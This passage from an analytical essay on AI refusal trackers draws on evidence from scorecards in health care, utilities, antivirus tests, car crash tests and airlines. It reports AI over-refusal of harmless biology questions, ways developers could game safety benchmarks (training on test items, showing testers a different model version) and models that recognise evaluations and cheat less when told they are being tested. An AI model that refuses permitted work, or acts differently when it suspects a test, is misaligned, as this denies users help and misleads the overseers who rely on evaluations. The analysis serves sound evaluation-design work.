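Only two states had such report cards, so anything else that changed in New York or Pennsylvania at the time could distort the result. Heart attack patients also made up only about a quarter of the elderly people who had bypass surgery. The study ends in 1994, which may have been too early to show the benefit at any hospitals that were investing in better care. *Hospital quality reporting and improvement in quality of care for patients*, a randomised trial elsewhere, found that publishing quality indicators did no harm but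 did not significantly improve care for heart attacks or heart failure.

An AI developer worried about its safety score faces a similar temptation. When its filter can't reliably classify a question about a pathogen as harmless, refusing is the safe choice, and a biologist with a legitimate question gets turned away like a high-risk patient. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed this pattern on BioTIER, refusing harmless requests most often when they were close to the boundary with harmful ones.

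BioTIER counts refusals, which is an advantage for SecureBio over surgeons' death rates, which exclude patients the surgeon turns away. Every model receives the same harmless requests, including the borderline ones, and each refusal lowers the utility score. New York could have done something similar by publishing the death rate for everyone admitted with a heart attack, whether or not they had surgery. Pennsylvania later developed a report card on heart attack patients.

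Refusing surgery also differs from refusing a question about pathogens, because every sick patient deserves treatment, while some people asking about pathogens should not get an answer. A biologist who is refused can put the same question to another model within a minute. That makes over-refusal less damaging than refusing surgery, but it also weakens the benefit of refusing dangerous requests.

### Nursing homes: what happened to the care nobody published

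Since 2002 the US government has published quality measures for nursing homes on its Nursing Home Compare website. It also had data on some measures it left off the site, which allows a direct test of the multitask model's prediction that effort will move towards whatever is scored.

In *Multitasking, Information Disclosure, and Product Quality*, Lu (2012) found that after report cards appeared, nursing homes improved on the published measures and got worse on the unpublished ones. Lu found no evidence that the homes had cut spending on staff or other inputs, so they seem to have redirected their effort rather than reduced it. Lu's companion paper, *How Do Nonprofits Respond to Quality Disclosure?*, found that nonprofit homes behaved much the same as commercial ones. A developer's public-spirited mission may therefore do little to protect qualities that no tracker measures.

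Other studies are less discouraging. Rachel Werner and colleagues reported in 2009 that aspects of care that were not publicly reported improved in nursing homes with high published scores, but stayed the same or got worse in homes with low ones. One explanation is that good managers improve everything together, while struggling homes have to move staff from one task to another. If AI companies are similar, the ones with the weakest safeguards would be the most likely to neglect jailbreak defences while they work on their BioTIER scores.

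*Does Information Matter?* used data from 1999 to 2005 to compare the few pilot states where the government first introduced the report cards with the rest. In general, it found no link between the report cards and either the quality of care or the demand for places, although homes with more competitors improved more than those with few. Lu, by contrast, found that demand had become sensitive to the published measures.

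Competition makes firms give customers what they want. Poor care in a nursing home harms the residents, so their families have a reason to choose a better home. AI developers have plenty of competitors, but few customers choose a language model for what it refuses to tell other people. Stronger competition would therefore probably raise utility scores and do little for safety scores.

Managers also have to believe the scores. *Health Care Providers and the Public Reporting of Nursing Home Quality* describes a 2004 survey of administrators in which 80% of respondents had looked at their first report card, but what they did next depended on whether they thought the scores were valid. Fewer than half of those surveyed replied, and the most interested were probably the most likely to reply. A developer who couldn't check any of SecureBio's requests might similarly dismiss a bad score, which is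 a reason to let developers see them despite the risk of gaming.

### Water bills and pollution ratings: who responded most

American water utilities seem to have responded to public reporting even though their customers can rarely switch to another supplier. A 1996 law made utilities send customers an annual report of any violations and the contaminants found. Bennear and Olmstead (2008), in *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"*, studied 517 water systems in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. The larger utilities, which had to mail the report directly to customers, cut their total violations by 30–44%. Severe health violations fell by 40–57%, according to the Transparency Policy Project, a research group that studies disclosure.

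Large utilities differ from small ones in many ways. They have more engineers and more money, for example, and might have improved faster even without the mailing requirement. Baker, Bennear and Olmstead (2022) also point out that the evidence came from a single state. Their national follow-up, *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?* (2023), again found fewer violations of the kind that customers were likely to notice. It found no evidence that utilities let other standards slip in exchange.

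This result is better than Lu's for nursing homes, perhaps partly because a water report has to cover violations in general, whereas Nursing Home Compare showed a selection of measures. When a report covers nearly everything, it's harder to shift problems into areas it doesn't measure. SecureBio's plan to add languages and other kinds of weapon would help for this reason, and testing longer conversations would help more.

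The water reports are also encouraging because they seem to have worked without any threat of lost sales. Utilities may have feared complaints to local politicians, or managers may have disliked signing a letter that admitted to a violation. Safety scores need similar pressure, since few customers will pay for safety. But the letters went to the homes of the people who drank the water, while the people at risk from a pandemic have probably never heard of the website where SecureBio publishes its results.

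Studies of corporate ratings have looked more closely at which firms respond. KLD, a rating agency, graded companies on their environmental record for investors who wanted to avoid polluters. When it expanded its coverage, it rated many firms for the first time, without their asking. *Shamed and Able* (Chatterji and Toffel, 2007) used this expansion to study more than 650 American firms. The largest improvements came from firms that had received poor ratings and could improve cheaply. *How Firms Respond to Being Rated* (2010), by the same researchers, developed the argument. According to Boston College's summary of that study, firms in highly regulated industries were also more likely to improve.

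A firm with an unusually bad record will often look better a few years later even without published scores, so some of the improvement may be a return to normal. Ratings can also be poor measures. In *How Well Do Social Ratings Actually Measure Corporate Social Responsibility?*, Chatterji, Levine and Toffel found that KLD's list of a firm's environmental "concerns" summarised its past record fairly well, but its list of "strengths" did not accurately predict pollution or violations.

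Good ratings may even have done harm. A study described in the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?* (2022) found that firms with favourable KLD ratings in the early 1990s went on to perform worse. This would be worrying for a scorecard that measured only safety, because the leader might become less cautious. The same effect could be useful if the scorecard also measured utility. Anthropic leads on safety and comes last on utility, so if it became a little less cautious, it might stop refusing questions about the history of biological weapons.

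Chicago Booth Review's *One Way to Tame Polluters* describes research by Sharkey and Bromley, who tracked toxic emissions from companies that KLD began rating between 2001 and 2004 and from others that stayed unrated. They found that firms responded to being rated whatever their rating, not just when it was poor. They also looked at how firms behave as more of their competitors are rated. If unrated firms clean up too, comparing the two groups will understate the effect of the ratings. SecureBio would have the same problem if it published some developers' scores and withheld others.

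If AI developers behave like the firms Chatterji and Toffel studied, those with low safety scores and a filter they can adjust should respond most. In mid-2026, Google and OpenAI fitted that description. Developers of downloadable models, such as DeepSeek, didn't, because they would have to retrain their models instead of adjusting a filter.

### Antivirus tests and fertility clinics: adding a second score

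Antivirus testing is closer to a refusal tracker than these scorecards are, because they publish one kind of failure or several that do not trade off against each other. An antivirus program can catch every virus by blocking every file, so independent laboratories also count the harmless files it blocks, known as false alarms. For many years, Virus Bulletin's VB100 award required a product to detect every item in a set of common viruses without raising a false alarm on a set of clean files. It now allows a small share of misses and a very low rate of false alarms. AV-Comparatives, an Austrian laboratory, lowers a product's award if it raises too many false alarms.

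The two measures work well together because the same customer suffers from both errors. A missed virus can destroy someone's files, and a false alarm can delete a program they need. Manufacturers therefore have a commercial reason to reduce both errors, even if no laboratory counts them. This incentive also makes it hard to tell how much publishing false-alarm counts changed manufacturers' behaviour. Measuring the effect would require each product's false-alarm rate from before and after the laboratories began counting, on files the manufacturers hadn't seen.

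The antivirus tests show that a second score can't stop every kind of cheating. In spring 2015, three testing laboratories, Virus Bulletin, AV-Comparatives and AV-TEST, announced that the Chinese company Qihoo 360 had sent them products that differed from the ones its customers used. The test versions ran a detection engine licensed from another firm, Bitdefender. The versions for Qihoo's main markets had that engine switched off and ran Qihoo's own instead. The laboratories said this would give users considerably less protection and more false alarms. They withdrew the awards they had given Qihoo that year, and soon did the same to Tencent, another Chinese company, over changes that seemed to help more in tests than in ordinary use.

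Qihoo could improve both scores, without trading one against the other, by submitting a different product. In the threshold model, that would appear as a rise in d, just as real progress would. A refusal tracker can't detect this kind of substitution from the scores alone. It needs to send its requests from ordinary customer accounts that the developer can't recognise, and to repeat some of them through other accounts. Substitution would be easier for an AI developer than it was for Qihoo, because the developer could apply a different API-level filter to the tester's account without changing the model.

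Fertility clinics had a problem more like the one in biology, because customers cared less about the second error. A US law of 1992 requires clinics to report their success rates, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention publishes them. A clinic can raise its birth rate by transferring several embryos at once, but this leads to more twins and triplets. These babies are more often premature, and their mothers face greater risks. Many patients who had waited years for a baby were willing to accept those risks, and some wanted twins. Reporting multiple births beside the birth rate shows which clinics succeed by taking these risks.

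Multiple births from fertility treatment fell, but the published figures were only one of several possible causes. American professional bodies issued limits on the number of embryos transferred from 1998 and later tightened them. Britain's regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, went further by setting clinics a target for multiple births, which it lowered in stages to 10%. The British rate fell from about a quarter of births after treatment in 2008 to under a tenth a decade later. Success rates didn't collapse, because clinics had become better at choosing and freezing embryos and could transfer one at a time.

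SecureBio would like to see the same in AI, with better technique letting developers reduce one error without increasing the other. But in Britain a regulator chose the second measure and pressed clinics to improve it. If the same holds for refusals, developers will mostly improve the utility score without outside pressure, but a body with some power over them will have to push for improvement in the safety score.

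### Which of these conditions refusal trackers meet

*Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) reviews the evidence on public scores in health care, education and finance. It examines how well the scores measure quality, how buyers and sellers respond, and whether the issuers are accurate and unbiased. The table applies these questions to the cases here. No case meets every condition, and the list comes from a few studies, some of them disputed.

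| What seems to help | Where it mattered | Does a refusal tracker have it? |
|---|---|---|
| The firm can improve quickly and cheaply | Poorly rated polluters; restaurants, whose scores rose within months | Yes for developers with filters, much less for downloadable models |
| People see the score without looking for it | Grades in windows; water reports in the post | No |
| Those who see it care about the failure it measures | Diners; people who drink the water | Yes for utility, rarely for safety |
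| The firm can't drop difficult cases from the score | Heart surgery, where it could | Yes, because every model gets the same requests |
| The score covers most of what matters | Water reports; nursing homes, where it didn't | No, since BioTIER leaves out jailbreaks and long conversations |
| The tester grades consistently and tests what customers get | Restaurant inspectors and Qihoo, where this failed | Mostly, if developers can't recognise the tester |

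SecureBio does well on the conditions it controls. Its fixed set of harmless requests solves the problem that undermined the heart surgery report cards, and its grading is more consistent than a restaurant inspector's. Publishing a second score does little to fix the remaining weaknesses, which concern readers.

Better presentation could make public scores more effective. In San Francisco, researchers worked with Yelp to show restaurants' hygiene scores, which were already public, on the pages people used to decide where to eat. According to *Digitizing Disclosure*, this reduced customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12% compared with others. A prominent warning on the pages of the worst restaurants reduced them by a further 9%, and restaurants that received a warning became less likely to receive a second.

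The equivalent for refusals would be to show both scores beside price and speed where companies choose a model, such as in the large cloud providers' catalogues. A biotechnology firm would then notice a poor utility score before signing a contract. The safety score would need a different reader, such as a government department that buys AI services, an insurer, or a cloud provider worried about bad publicity after an attack. Any of these could refuse to deal with a developer whose model answers nearly every dangerous request, and most developers would find that harder to ignore than a low ranking on SecureBio's website.

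## Evidence of gaming: scores that improve without the behaviour

Showing refusal scores to large buyers would give developers more reason to improve their models, but also more reason to improve only the scores. There appears to be no published case of a developer gaming a refusal tracker, but car makers, airlines and AI companies have all raised other public scores by more than they improved their products, sometimes without breaking any rule.

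### Improving only what the test covers

In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which crash-tests cars sold in the US, introduced a harder frontal test in which only the driver's-side quarter of the car's front hits a barrier. By mid-2016, 13 manufacturers had changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of those then earned the top rating, "good".

In IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016), engineers crashed the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had a "good" rating for the driver's side. Only the Hyundai Tucson would have earned a "good" on the passenger's side. Three would have rated acceptable, two marginal, and the Toyota RAV4 poor. The RAV4's structure moved 13 inches further into the cabin in the passenger-side test than in the driver-side test, and the door came open.

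A spot check suggests that the test caused the difference. The engineers also ran an older test, which uses 40% of the car's front, on the passenger's side of the RAV4 and the Honda CR-V, and both did well. Countries with right-hand-drive cars run the older test on that side, so manufacturers that sell worldwide have to strengthen both sides, whereas only IIHS ran the newer test.

It would be harsh to call this cheating, since IIHS had encouraged manufacturers to start with the driver's side because every car has a driver. Drivers also seem to have benefited. According to IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits*, a driver in a car rated good is 12% less likely to die in a frontal crash than a driver in one rated poor.

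A second score then helped close the gap. The Auto Channel's *IIHS Crash Ratings Mid-size Cars* (2017) reports that IIHS began rating the passenger's side in 2017 and required a good or acceptable result for its top 2018 award. Safe Home Alabama's *Good Ratings for Five Small SUVs in Passenger-Side Small Overlap Crash Test* reports that five of seven small SUVs earned a good passenger-side rating in a later round. The comparison with one in seven is rough, since the models may have differed.

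The new score worked because it measured what manufacturers had neglected. For BioTIER, the equivalent would be a score for jailbreaks or for requests in other languages, whereas the utility score measures a different problem.

The best evidence from AI is an experiment in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), a study of LM Arena, the site where users vote on pairs of answers. The researchers trained a model on a fixed amount of data and varied how much of it came from the site. As that share rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test with questions closely resembling the site's, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model improved little on other tasks.

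Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data, so they could have done the same. Singh and colleagues don't show that either company did it to climb the ranking. It would be even easier for a developer that obtained BioTIER, because its model would have only 542 requests to learn.

A developer could also game the scores more subtly, by tuning a filter to the test. Marshall and colleagues varied the length, tone and directness of BioTIER's requests so that models couldn't rely on alarming words. But the harmless requests are generally shorter and more conceptual than the dangerous ones. A filter that blocked long, practical biology questions might therefore score fairly well on both safety and utility while turning away working scientists.

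A developer could build such a filter without meaning to game the scores, by adjusting it until both rose. Some of BioTIER's harmless requests are detailed and practical, which limits how well the filter would work. XSTest and RefusalBench protect better against it because they match safe and unsafe requests closely.

### Submitting a different version

Singh and colleagues also found that some companies could test many unpublished versions of a model on LM Arena and publish only the best score. Between January and March 2025 they identified 27 such versions from Meta, which was about to launch Llama 4, ten from Google and none from academic laboratories.

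Trying many versions can raise a score even if none is better than the others. The researchers submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Those scores had margins of error of about 21 points, which implies a standard error of about 11. The best of 27 identical copies would on average score about two standard errors, or 22 points, too high through luck alone.

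The gain can be larger when the versions really differ. Two versions of another model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. The paper's simulations are less helpful because the reported gain is about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Eight of the 13 researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on LM Arena, and they disclose this.

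Luck affects BioTIER scores much less. Each safety score averages 3,980 replies (ten to each of 398 requests), so random variation between runs gives it a standard error of at most 0.8 points. The highest-scoring of 27 identical copies would gain less than two points by chance. A developer that tried 27 different versions could gain more by choosing the one that happened to suit BioTIER's requests.

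The clearest AI case of submitting a different product came in April 2025, when Meta released Llama 4 Maverick for anyone to download but gave LM Arena a version tuned for conversation. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LM Arena said Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the model to suit human preferences.

LM Arena released more than 2,000 comparisons with the customised version. That version's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). AI News reported that when the site tested the public version, several older rival models beat it, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

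Meta replied that it experiments with many versions and that this one was optimised for chat. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the site's rules didn't specifically forbid customised models and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the name. But Meta did not say that the score came from a different model from the one people could download.

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, was blunter as he was leaving the company. He told the *Financial Times* that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. So the score almost certainly misrepresented the public model, as Qihoo's antivirus awards had misrepresented its product.

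Nobody has shown that an AI developer has applied a stricter filter to a refusal tracker's account. Even without such targeting, the tests differ from ordinary use, because BioTIER tests models through the API and most people use consumer apps. SecureBio also chooses each model's highest public reasoning setting, which many users won't. xAI changed its refusal rate by up to 20 points by editing a system prompt, so a developer could easily improve its API scores and leave its app unchanged.

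### Moving results across a cut-off

Since 1987 large US airlines have had to report their delays to the Department of Transportation, which ranks them by the share of flights that arrive less than 15 minutes late. An airline improves its ranking by turning a 15-minute delay into a 14-minute one, but gets no credit for cutting an hour's delay to half an hour.

Forbes, Lederman and Tombe (2015), in *Quality Disclosure Programs and Internal Organizational Practices*, looked for signs that airlines were exploiting this. They used each flight's touchdown time to predict how late it would reach the gate. For example, a plane that lands nine minutes late and should take six minutes to reach the gate has a predicted delay of 15 minutes. Flights with a predicted delay of 15 minutes were significantly more likely than others to reach the gate exactly one minute sooner than predicted, according to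 the American Economic Association's *How do firms respond to quality disclosure requirements?* (2015).

An earlier draft, *Quality Disclosure and Gaming* (2011), reports that Continental Airlines planes expected to be 15 to 16 minutes late took about 13% less time to reach the gate than those with an expected delay under ten minutes. They were also faster than planes with much longer delays, whose passengers had more reason to want help. Some of the improvement was real and some came from misreported arrival times.

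Only some airlines gamed the ranking. From 1995 Continental paid each full-time employee $65 in any month when it ranked in the top five of ten airlines, and TWA soon introduced a similar bonus. Three other airlines introduced bonuses after 2000 but required first or second place among 17 or more airlines, which they almost never achieved. Forbes and colleagues found no gaming at those three, or at airlines without a bonus. Apparently, a public ranking led to gaming only when the staff who could change the result had a reachable reward for doing so.

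AI developers may work the same way. Tying the filter team's bonus to a BioTIER score would be more worrying than the tracker alone.

Airlines set their own timetables. Forbes, Lederman and Wither (2019), in *Quality disclosure when firms set their own quality targets*, point out that an airline can improve its punctuality score simply by scheduling more time for each flight. Chinese AI companies have similar freedom when they write the questions for their own refusal tests.

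BioTIER currently has no cut-off, but Marshall and colleagues hope that developers will adopt a minimum safety baseline and that regulators will refer to standard benchmarks like theirs. If a regulator set a pass mark of 90%, a developer at 88% would have a strong reason to raise its score by two points quickly, while one at 40% might not try.

### Changing the form of the answer

LM Arena's voters liked Maverick's long, cheerful answers. Style should have less effect on BioTIER's graders, because they check only for the requested information. Adding warnings to a dangerous answer or leaving it partly unfinished therefore doesn't raise its safety score.

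The same rule is lenient towards vague answers to harmless requests. Most of BioTIER's harmless requests are conceptual, so a textbook explanation often counts as an answer. The same sort of general explanation counts as a refusal when it is given in reply to a dangerous request for a detailed method. A model that avoided practical detail throughout biology could therefore do well on both scores.

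That policy would poorly serve a biologist with a failed experiment, though some people would call it sensible for a public chatbot. The utility score would hardly reflect the poor service. Partial answers are already common on RefusalBench, but nobody has shown that developers chose them to improve a score. SecureBio plans to grade the quality of answers, which would help.

### When a model recognises the test

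A score can also mislead when the developer has done nothing to inflate it. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported results from its own tests in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. In 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended.

Models don't always disclose that they suspect they are being evaluated. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites an earlier test by the same institute in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. The two studies may have measured recognition differently, so the 80% and 96% figures don't show a trend.

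Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick experiment that gave models a task with a tempting way to cheat. Adding a line saying the task was part of a benchmark cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of attempts to 7%. Fable 5.1's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The post calls these results very tentative, and they come from one task.

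Anthropic's own audit found that awareness of being tested influenced a substantial choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43% of transcripts. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticises the company for saying little or nothing about whether this made the model's behaviour look better or worse, or by how much.

A model's behaviour can look worse in a test than in real use. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, who compared how often six models heeded warnings in a safety test and in similar real tasks. All six heeded them less often in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, although they mentioned being tested far more often there.

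The models' beliefs about the test's purpose seemed to matter most. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they guessed the purpose correctly, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought they were supposed to resist malicious instructions and so distrust the warnings. The test tasks matched the real ones only approximately, and six models is a small sample.

These studies mostly concern agents doing long tasks in simulated environments, which can reveal that the task is a test. BioTIER's requests offer fewer clues because they are single messages, and some look like questions a student might type. A model that did detect the test might refuse more if it took a request for a safety check, or less if it took it for a check for over-refusal. If it identified the type of check correctly for each request, both scores would be too high.

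### What the utility score would expose

The table lists each way of raising a safety score with the closest documented case. Only the LM Arena, Qihoo and airline cases involve companies that benefited from a public rating by using these methods.

| How the safety score rises | Closest documented case | Would the utility score expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| The model refuses more biology requests of every kind | Fable 5's first biology filter, which was not a response to a score | Yes |
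| The developer trains on the known requests | An experiment with LM Arena data; no company caught | No |
| A filter reacts to wording or style | Filters on BioSecBench-Refusal, with no sign of gaming | Only if the harmless requests have a similar style |
| The tester gets a different version | Llama 4 Maverick on LM Arena; Qihoo's antivirus program | No |
| The developer aims just above a pass mark | Continental and TWA | Only if it refuses more harmless requests to get there |
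| The model gives vaguer answers | Partial answers on RefusalBench, cause unknown | Rarely |

The utility score blocks the easiest way to raise a safety score, which is to refuse more requests of every kind. This is useful because a developer can refuse more without seeing the test requests or being dishonest. But a developer that wants a better safety score without doing the research might then turn to methods that raise or preserve both scores, which outsiders would find harder to detect.

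### How well the defences work

SecureBio's main defence is to restrict who can see the requests. It forbids companies to train on any part of its tests and gives them only overall scores, so that they can't work on individual items. It also adds canary strings, distinctive pieces of text that help it detect whether a test has leaked.

Reporting only overall scores does little to prevent gaming of BioTIER, because a developer that has the requests can run them itself and see which ones its model answers.

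Restricting access also makes BioTIER harder for outsiders to check. SpeechMap publishes everything, so outsiders can check it, but any developer can also train on it. SecureBio's choice seems right for biology, because some of the dangerous requests are themselves informative. SecureBio could still let a few independent biologists review the full set and publish their opinion.

The hold-out set is a stronger defence. SecureBio withholds some items from everyone outside the organisation and regularly checks whether models score worse on them than on the rest, as they would if they had memorised the rest.

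A small hold-out set would catch only blatant gaming. Suppose a model refuses about 70% of dangerous requests and treats each one the same way every time. With 50 hidden requests, the gap between its public and hidden scores would have to be about 13 or 14 points to be statistically significant at the 5% level. With 100 requests it would have to be about 10 points, and with 400 about 6.

The hidden requests might also be harder than the known ones. SecureBio can allow for this by measuring the same gap in models from developers that have never had the known requests. It can't compare BioTIER with another organisation's benchmark in the same way, because benchmark results often disagree even without gaming. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) ran 12 models on four safety benchmarks and found no evidence that the rankings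 agreed. Their measure of agreement was 0.10, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

Hidden requests don't stay completely hidden, either, because SecureBio has to send them to the developer's own servers to test a commercial model. Singh and colleagues make this point about LM Arena, where companies that serve their models through their own API can collect every question the site sends them. Unless a developer agrees not to keep the requests, each run makes the hold-out set slightly less secret.

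Regularly replacing some of the requests would limit the damage from gaming. SecureBio plans to update BioTIER as new threats emerge, but new requests can change a score even when the model hasn't changed, as new items did in the Transparency Index. Running the old and new sets on the same models at the same time and publishing both results would solve this. Readers could still follow the trend, and the requests a developer already knew would lose their value to it after about a year.

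Unannounced re-runs can detect when a developer relaxes its safeguards after a good result, as SecureBio's July re-runs showed, but they can't establish whether the developer meant to mislead anyone.

None of this helps if the developer recognises the tester's account, so SecureBio would also need to use ordinary accounts and consumer apps. Testing this way is slower, and a developer might suspend an ordinary account that sends hundreds of questions about pathogens. A random sample of 40 requests would be enough to reveal a large difference between the two sets of results, but not one of five points.

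Singh and colleagues recommend that LM Arena publish every result, including those for private versions, and limit each company to perhaps three versions at a time. SecureBio could likewise state how many versions it tested for each developer before release, then repeat the tests on the public version on launch day.

### Who pays the testers

A tester also needs to be willing to publish a bad result. Several AI firms and two philanthropic funders, Sentinel Bio and Coefficient Giving, helped pay for BioTIER's development. Marshall and colleagues declare no conflict of interest and state that the funders had no role in the risk classification, requests, method, analysis or writing, and didn't review the paper before submission.

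The acknowledgments don't include the firms' names, which makes the statement harder to assess. With the names, readers could check whether the firms that paid had received better scores or earlier access to the requests.

SecureBio has published rules for its assessments. It sometimes asks companies to cover the cost of a test, but discloses this and never accepts money that depends on the result. Developers see reports in advance and can ask it to remove confidential business information, but can't remove unfavourable findings. SecureBio publishes its own report beside the company's where disclosure is appropriate.

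These rules build on AEF-1, a standard that SecureBio helped write as a member of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of 12 organisations that test AI. The standard covers testers' access to models, conflicts of interest, control over analysis, openness about methods and protection of sensitive information. An open letter from the Forum, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), adds that testers working inside AI companies should not have other significant commercial business with them. The letter doesn't address public trackers, and people could disagree about whether a contribution to BioTIER's costs would count as such business.

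Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that many of the Forum's members are too close to the industry because they share its donors and exchange staff with it. His follow-up, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, lists gaps in AEF-1. The AEF-1 employment check misses recent jobs at an AI company, past consulting and pending job offers. AEF-1 also lets donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and it can't stop a tester from going easy on a company in hope of being invited back.

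These are reasons for suspicion, but he gives no example of a BioTIER score that a donor or company influenced. Such ties can matter, though, as they have in financial auditing. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, recall that Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud. They also cite research showing that such incentives bias audits in management's favour.

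The pressure may grow. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that the heads of six large technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary pledge in September 2026 to work with independent evaluators. With no common rules, the companies have much more power in these relationships than the evaluators.

A public tracker is less exposed to pressure from developers than most evaluation work, because SecureBio can test a released model without the developer's approval. But SecureBio also tests unreleased models, which requires the developer's cooperation, and it may hesitate to embarrass a company that gives it access. It could guard against this simply by fixing the tracker's test dates and publication rules in advance, so that nobody at SecureBio has to decide whether to publish a particular company's bad score.
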